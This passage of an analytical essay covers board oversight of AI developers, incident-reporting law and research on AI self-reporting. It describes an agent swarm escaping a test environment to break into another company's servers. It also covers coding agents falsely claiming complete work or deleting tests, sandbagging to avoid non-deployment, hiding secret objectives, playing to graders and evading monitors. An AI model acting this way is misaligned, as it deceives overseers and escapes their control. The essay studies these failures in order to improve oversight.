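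In May 2024 the new board created a safety and security committee led by Taylor, two other directors and Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive helped to run the body that would review his own safety decisions. Former employees thought his presence weakened it, according to Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned*, and he later left the committee.

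### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

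On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

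The researchers had already written to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their departure had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

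Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have passed on something that a reasonable policy forbade. A company could also enforce a vague policy only against people who embarrass it. Either way, other employees now know that three people who did this kind of work lost their jobs, and if they can't tell what the policy forbids, they will say less to the next investigator.

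OpenAI could have reduced the risk with a written agreement before METR started. The agreement could have listed what investigators could see, named someone to rule quickly on doubtful documents, and sent any alleged breach to a board committee instead of the managers whose work METR was examining. The company could still have dismissed someone for a real leak, but people with less at stake in the investigation would have made the decision.

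### What developers must report, and to whom

California and New York have passed laws on incidents at the largest AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
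| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office for AI oversight | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

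What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

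The break-in at Hugging Face might not meet any of these conditions. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, though he thinks a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. OpenAI revealed the incident anyway, but another developer might decide it had no duty to.

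SB 53 therefore has the same weakness that Boeing's rules would have had with MCAS, because the developer must judge how serious an event was before it knows whether to report it. A better trigger for reporting would be any case of a model reaching a computer system outside its test environment without permission. An engineer could apply that rule without estimating the risk of death, and there would be enough cases to learn from. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

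All these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI's agents apparently got into Hugging Face several days before OpenAI knew about it. A developer with poor monitoring may discover an incident months late and still report it on time, or never discover it and miss no deadline. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A missing summary is easy to notice because it is due on a schedule, whereas nobody outside the company knows when to expect an incident report.

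The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold for its strictest duties. A developer that feared bad publicity would therefore gain little financially by reporting its own violations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

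### Complaints that must reach directors

SB 53 also specifies a document that directors must receive, which Delaware's judges have avoided doing. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints from employees who work on these risks. They must update an employee who complains every month on the investigation, and at least once a quarter they must share the complaints and the company's responses with its officers and directors. A complaint that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing need not be shared with that person.

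Boeing's directors received a count of Speak Up reports. An AI developer's directors should receive the complaints themselves, so that managers cannot summarize twenty worried messages as evidence of a healthy reporting culture. This would also make it harder for directors to plead ignorance. A director who receives a complaint and does nothing is much more exposed to a claim that she ignored a red flag than one who never heard of it.

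But a quarter is a long time in AI development, and the channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team or a contractor may be the first to notice a problem. The victims at eXp fell outside the company's complaint system for a similar reason.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against these employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention private evaluators, so an employee who reported a concern to METR might have less protection than one who reported it to the attorney general, even if the company had invited METR in. New York's law has no equivalent channel to directors. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since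 August 2, 2026.

### Internal auditors

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers have internal auditors who report directly to the board, as large public companies commonly do. These auditors could find controls that are documented but not carried out, give directors a more accurate account of the risks, and receive employees' concerns. Schuett conceded that the auditors would slow work down, that senior managers might compromise their independence, and that their usefulness would depend on how well they could spot bad practice.

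Several companies have now endorsed something similar. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use
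- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others

This is close to the reporting system that *Caremark* and *Marchand* call for, but more detailed than anything a Delaware judge has set out. It is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

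The accord could still matter in a Delaware court. Directors whose company signed it and then set up no such committee would struggle to argue that they had never considered model safety something the board should monitor. Directors whose committee met but heard little would have a much better defence, as the directors of AmSouth did.

Internal auditors also need firm rules. Developers' published safety policies often state that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who decides or who can veto it. An auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. If the policy specified that training stops when a model passes a named test, and that only a particular board committee can restart it, she could check the date of the test result against the dates when training stopped and the committee restarted it.

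### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of September 2026, Amodei goes further than internal audit and proposes that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and controls on the pace of development.

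Without waiting for a law, Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR was getting such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people and that the company could not veto their conclusions.

METR's first results show what this kind of access can uncover. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a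 speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The indicator's figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so it does not contradict the public statement. The statement was accurate but selective, like the summary Blue Bell's directors heard when managers told them an audit had gone well, and METR could notice this only because it had both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

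#### Secrecy

Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but it could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

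The table is a good idea because it shows readers what is missing, but they can't infer much from the gaps. Buyers in Grossman's market assume the worst about a blank box because a seller with good apples has no reason to leave it blank. A developer with reassuring evidence, however, would still redact its training methods to keep them from competitors, just as a developer with alarming evidence would.

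Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgments at all. She argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Models do well on various tests, but they may simply have been trained to do so. An accountant can publish a meaningful one-page opinion because there are agreed standards for checking a company's books. An AI evaluator who announces that risk is low is reporting a judgment that other experts might not share and can't dispute without seeing the evidence.

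Cotra's argument is a strong reason to publish more, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest from everyone. Directors and regulators are not Anthropic's competitors, so a board committee, or a government office bound by confidentiality, could read METR's unredacted report. They would not replace the wider group of experts she wants, but they could ask METR which redacted evidence worried it most.

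#### Independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

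METR seems to have fewer financial conflicts of interest than the outside auditors who lost clients after exposing fraud. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the review, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also published a finding that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to word differently. But METR needs the company's permission to do another review, and a developer that disliked a report could choose another evaluator the next year.

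Anthropic has also chosen a different kind of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy might meet these criteria and still be reluctant to offend a developer whose products its clients use.

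#### Cost

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for about 800 evaluators if each costs $500,000 a year. METR's review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half of one person's working year, and included about fifteen interviews. The leading developers can clearly afford more scrutiny than this. Recruiting evaluators who understand the work well enough to notice what a manager has left out may be harder, because the developers want to hire the same people.

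Smaller developers might not be able to afford it, so some critics complain of regulatory capture, saying that the leading companies are proposing rules only they can meet. A law could address this by applying only to developers above a certain scale, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different worry. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a way to slow the industry down. Karpf is willing to take the concern seriously but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

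### Lessons for boards, and who could enforce them

The boards of AI developers could adopt most of what the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked without any change in the law. A list of documents it must receive would help the accord's committee more than a general duty to discuss safety. The committee could require managers to report every case of a model reaching an outside system without permission and every safety test that was cancelled or cut short, and to send it the evaluators' unredacted report. It could also ask for the private and public versions of each risk report with the differences marked. Directors could use all of these without knowing how to train a model, and the marked versions would have shown them the two accounts of Anthropic's acceleration side by side.

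The committee could also decide beforehand what it will do when a model crosses a warning threshold, and who can overrule that decision. Otherwise managers will have to decide whether to delay a product just when delay is most expensive, and they may persuade themselves that a result barely under the threshold, such as 1.97 against a limit of 2, is comfortably below it.

Company law helps much less when a board doesn't want to do this. Shareholders enforce it, and an AI developer's shareholders gain when it moves fast. Their lawsuits can recover the company's losses but not a bystander's. The lawsuits are also slow. Blue Bell's outbreak was in 2015, and the Delaware Supreme Court took until 2019 to decide that Marchand's suit could even go ahead. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times in those four years.

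A public regulator with its own legal powers is better suited to enforcing rules against harm to outsiders. Bank supervisors are useful because a bank can't ask them to leave. Amodei's comparison therefore holds only if a law gives embedded evaluators, or the agency that receives their reports, the same security. The agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no company hired its own. It could also rotate them, because people who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of what is normal. The FAA's experience with delegates on Boeing's payroll shows how badly a regulator can do when it relies on the company's staff.

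When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. That removes the conflict in the $300 million example, at least on paper. But the attorney general can enforce the commitment only after learning how the directors reached a decision, so her office would routinely need the committee's papers and the evaluators' full reports.

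## What AI systems report about their own conduct

AI developers often depend on their own systems for accounts of what those systems have done. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software by itself, may work for hours and then write a one-page summary. Whoever reads it is in much the same position as a director reading a management report.

AI agents' summaries of their own work are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found that 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In another case they examined, an agent said it had repaired a database by making sure that its tables existed, but its code threw away every instruction for creating a table. The user found out only by restarting the server.

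Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code and to say how much they had covered. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread, even though reading one line of a file counted as reading it. In 409 of those runs the model claimed its review was complete, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted it.

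Excluding the 152 reviews that reported a gap, only 37 per cent had covered every file. A reader who assumed that an unqualified report meant a complete review would therefore have been wrong more often than right. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so it may well be less common in everyday work.

Delegation did not make the models' reports more honest. When the researchers required six of the models to share the work with subordinate agents, the models generally covered more files, but in 83 to 100 per cent of the incomplete reviews they still did not disclose that the review was incomplete. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

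### Training in place of sanctions

An officer who hides a failed test risks his job and his bonus. A model has no career or savings to lose, so developers influence it mainly through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores them. Training then adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This works even if the model doesn't remember or fear low scores.

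Developers have more control over a model than a board has over a manager, because they can set the reward for each kind of report and repeat the training thousands of times. But the grader is also an overseer and may have less information than the model about what happened. If the grader reads only the final summary, a model that covers 60 of 100 files and reports 60 may score lower than one that covers 60 and reports 100. When that happens, training makes false reports more common, although nobody intended it to.

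OpenAI thought something like this had happened to its o3 model. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 93.6 per cent of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Such training might have reduced the problem, but it had not eliminated it.

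Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when the rewards favour honesty. In one of their experiments, small models judged whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which no test can prove. The researchers always rewarded "correct", even when the program was faulty, so a model could bluff safely. On a faulty program, honesty pays better on average only if:

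chance that the checker accepts the proof × reward for an accepted proof > reward for the bluff

One model's proofs passed 73.5 per cent of the time before this training, so the reward for an accepted proof had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff for honest attempts to earn as much on average. Across this and similar tasks, no model trained above the threshold ended up bluffing nearly all the time. Some models trained just below it also stayed honest, because their proofs improved quickly enough with practice for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing.

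Similarly, for companies to report their own misconduct, disclosure must not leave them worse off than silence. But a developer can also reward honesty too much. When the average reward for a proof was three times the reward for bluffing, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These models were judging programs, not their own conduct, but excessive rewards for admitting misconduct might similarly produce false admissions.

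### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to stop disclosure from costing the model anything. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
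3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty.
4. Training applies this second score only to the confession, so admitting to cheating cannot lower the score for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions by AI systems to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep what he gained. No prosecutor could safely offer companies these terms, because even a discount on the fine can make misconduct more profitable, as Admati and colleagues showed.

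Confession training avoids part of this problem. Because the reward for confessing never affects the answer, the model does not learn to cheat in order to have something to confess. But confessing does not take away any reward the answer earned through cheating, so training can go on teaching the model to cheat.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22 per cent of those violations.

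Barak and colleagues think it will usually be easier for a model to be honest with the second grader than to cheat it too. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Suppose a confession that falsely denied the cheating would also fool the grader half the time. An honest confession would then be more likely to be rewarded if it convinced the grader more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it beat the tests.

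OpenAI tested this idea by using the same weak grader for a model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted words poorly, so the model learned to print "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. It cheated more as training went on, but it also confessed more reliably, until it admitted nearly every failure.

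The argument is weaker when misconduct is hard to explain. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a complicated way. If it doesn't mention the tampering, the grader has a 1 per cent chance of noticing. If it explains honestly, the grader has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model does better by confessing to a trivial fault instead. The developer could correct this by making the penalty for leaving out serious misconduct ten times the penalty for an inaccurate explanation. The average penalty would then be higher for hiding the tampering than for explaining it, just as a large fine for bribery makes up for the low chance of detection.

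A later round of confession training also produced an apparent setback on tests of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. In these tests, the model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most cases the grader counted as missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. An overseer who read only the admission might conclude that the model was careless.

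Confessions also follow a fixed form, which can leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the grader does not need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, so developers can include confessions throughout ordinary training instead of only in special safety exercises that a model might learn to recognise.

### Admitting a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) asked whether a model that learned to admit small errors would also admit to a secret aim, which is more serious than breaking a rule about sentence length.

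Researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answered correctly and one in which it gave a false answer. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, then gave it long assignments with a secret second objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one assignment, it had to plan a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outsider.

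Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective. Afterwards, its answers to direct questions almost perfectly distinguished runs with a secret objective from runs without one. The F1 score, which falls with missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task. As in OpenAI's work, the training did not make the model less likely to carry out the misconduct.

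This is an impressive result for so little training, none of which mentioned secret objectives. But the training also made the model less obedient. It followed the developer's instruction over a conflicting one from the user 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Since the model had been told to keep its objective secret, some of its apparent honesty may have been disobedience. The objective was also written in the model's instructions, and a model may be less able to describe an objective it acquired through training.

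In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to report their own misbehavior as it happened, without being asked. The researchers collected examples of models pursuing secret side tasks and inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each step that served the secret task. They then trained each model on about 400 pairs of examples.

Before the training, GPT-4.1 completed its secret task undetected in 56 per cent of cases in 15 new test environments. The training cut this to 6 per cent, with almost no false alarms during innocent work. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure fell from 41 to 9 per cent. The models also reported some misconduct that nobody had told them to commit, such as leaking confidential information.

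The researchers compared this with having a separate model monitor for suspicious actions. These monitors missed 38 to 46 per cent of the attacks that the trained models reported. Some deliberate attempts to defeat each method succeeded, but those that defeated one tended not to defeat the other, so using both worked best.

### If developers penalise what the model admits

OpenAI's amnesty protects an answer only while the model is learning to confess. A developer that discovers cheating will want to stop it, perhaps by training the model against the answers it confessed to. The model would then receive a penalty that it could have avoided by not confessing.

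Suppose a model cheats on 100 answers and confesses to 90. If the developer penalises those 90 answers, the model should cheat less in those ways. But the other ten keep their reward, so repeated training favours the kinds of cheating the model does not confess to. The developer may see confessions fall from 90 to 5 and think the problem is nearly solved, when the remaining cheating has become harder to see. Boeing's directors had a similar problem interpreting a fall in Speak Up reports.

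This can happen without the model planning it. The selection would have the same effect if the model failed to confess to the ten because it did not recognise them as cheating.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They found that penalising a model for disclosing misconduct in its reasoning or final output can teach it to hide the misconduct. The experiment did not test confessions, which are rewarded separately for honesty and so might withstand this pressure, but it is a good reason for caution.

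Developers can still act on what they learn. If a model confesses that it passed a test by editing the test file, they can lock the file and train again without penalising the answer it confessed to. A board does something similar when it replaces a bonus scheme that rewards cheating but keeps the manager who reported the problem. Developers could also keep some confessions out of training and use them only to measure how often the model misbehaves.

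Another option is to separate the reporter from the model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that developers switch off during ordinary work, so training the reporter cannot change how the main model behaves. Li and colleagues tried a related approach, questioning their trained copy of GPT-4.1 about work that the original had done. The copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well, recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by a plausible cover story.

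Even with a separate reporter, developers who train the main model against every admission will still favour misconduct that the reporter misses.

### Reports written to please the grader

Honesty training might make a model honest, or it might only teach the model that its grader rewards honesty. Both kinds of model will tell the truth as long as the grader rewards it, so a test under those conditions cannot distinguish them.

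In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which developed the model's abilities and included no safety training.

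They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents. According to these, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke it:

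| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's results by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

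The researchers also tried harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong in some tests and uncertain in others.

The study covers one training run, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs. It does not show that the o3 model OpenAI released would break promises this often. But the result is worrying because developers are using more reinforcement learning, and pleasing the grader works on almost any task.

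A report from such a model partly reflects what the model believes its reader rewards. Confession training could still work. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a model that tries to please graders might confess reliably while it expects an honesty grader to read the confession. The risk is that it will confess less reliably when it believes that nobody is grading it, or that the reader would prefer good news.

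A long record of honest reports in tests does not rule this out, because a model that aims to please its grader would earn the same record. An overseer also can't find out just by offering the model a choice between its grader and its users. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reprint, a model reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that.

An overseer could give two copies of a model the same record of finished work and ask each to list the faults. The overseer would tell one copy that the reader hopes to release the product today, and the other that the reader is looking for reasons to delay. If the first copy's list is shorter, the model is adjusting its report to its reader. Matching lists are weaker evidence of honesty, since the model may have detected the test.

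### Hiding the truth and not knowing it

A duty to report helps when an officer knows about a problem and would rather keep it quiet, but not when the officer hasn't noticed it. Models' false reports come from both concealment and unnoticed errors, and the two kinds can look identical. The agent's false description of its database repair may have been an unnoticed error. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions in its experiments came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake.

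Models also seem to describe their own habits poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves barely matched their behaviour. This may be because training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making the description fit its conduct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that the reasons a model gives for an answer need not reflect how it reached it, even when the model has no incentive to deceive.

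A model that can't describe its own habits accurately may also admit to things it has not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba did so in at most 2.5 per cent.

False admissions, like false alerts to a board, can outnumber true ones when the real problem is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of models have a dangerous trait and 90 per cent of those models admit it. If 20 per cent of the harmless models also say they have the trait, only about 19 per cent of admissions are true. That share rises to about 65 per cent if only 2.5 per cent of the harmless models say so.

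Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to improve what models can report about themselves. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, then trained a single add-on that made the copies describe those habits. They tested the add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its grader's biases and hide this. Without the add-on, the model reported 2 of its 52 trained habits. With it, the model reported 16 but never mentioned the aim behind them, which was to score well with the grader.

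The missing aim could be a secret that the add-on failed to extract, or something the model couldn't put into words even though it could describe many of the resulting habits.

Training a model to confess can go wrong if the developer confuses ignorance with concealment. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When they trained it to call its answers false although it apparently believed them, most of the later honesty about secret objectives disappeared. Much of that honesty returned when they trained it to report what it believed. A grader that marks down every inaccurate confession may therefore teach a model to guess the grader's judgment instead of reporting its own beliefs.

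Sometimes researchers can show that the knowledge is still there. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model on logic puzzles, and in some runs it learned to bluff almost every time. They could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity, using a simple statistical test they had set up before that training. Because the model had not lost the information, better rewards might have got it to give the honest answer.

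A model that lacks the information cannot report accurately, even with better rewards. Its developer has to make it gather evidence first. For example, the model could check the log of files it opened before claiming to have read them all. That would have helped with many of the false reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests. It would help much less with questions about why the model did something, because no log records its motives.

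## Checking an AI system without relying on its own account

The log of files an agent has opened is an independent channel, like a laboratory report sent straight to a director. Developers have several others. They can read a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before its answer or action. They can use *interpretability* methods, which examine the numbers inside the model. They can also have an auditor, human or AI, question the model and watch what it does. Directors have no equivalent of most of these channels. But developers also train the agent, and the training can distort what some of the channels show.

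### Action logs

An action log lists the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. The agent doesn't write the log, so it can't leave out an action unless it can alter the log or work somewhere that isn't logged. A person or another model searches the entries for anything the user did not authorise.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test it could not convert. Anyone who compared its statement with the changed files could have found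 the deletion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a much lower figure. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

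A completion is a single response, though, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If one completion in 10,000 is bad and a session has 200 completions, about 2 per cent of sessions contain a bad one. Anthropic and Zhang counted different behaviours, so their figures are not directly comparable. But an overseer who sees a tiny percentage should ask whether it is a percentage of completions, sessions or something else.

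Logs are weakest at showing why an agent did something. An agent that deletes a test file may be removing an obsolete test or hiding a failure. An agent that deliberately does mediocre work may leave the same log as one that is trying its best. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, but this is only mildly reassuring because monitoring is least likely to find that kind of misconduct.

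### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can reveal the missing motive. The agent in Zhang's example wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported the conversion as complete. A monitor, usually another model, reads such reasoning and flags suspicious passages for a person to follow up. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

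*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed three kinds of test for how much a model's reasoning reveals. Researchers can change something in the model's instructions and check whether the reasoning shows the effect. They can ask a monitor which steps the model took to reach its answer. They can also ask the monitor to predict a property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats.

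A test of the first kind found a serious gap. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to make difficult diagnoses. In one task, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers had the model reason through each case up to 2,000 times, then repeated this with one fact removed, such as the patient's sex.

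Suppose the model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly when given the fact and 40 per cent without it. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers it gives with the fact, or 20 per cent, depended on the fact. If the model's reasoning reveals what influenced it, at least 20 per cent of those correct answers should come with reasoning that uses the fact.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers in the thyroid task, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The model's reasoning almost never described either influence. The model could hardly ever get these cases right without reasoning first, so the reasoning was not just a justification for an answer it could already produce.

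The researchers also took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact only when the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Both facts had therefore affected the answers mostly by changing the reasoning, although the model did not give them as reasons there.

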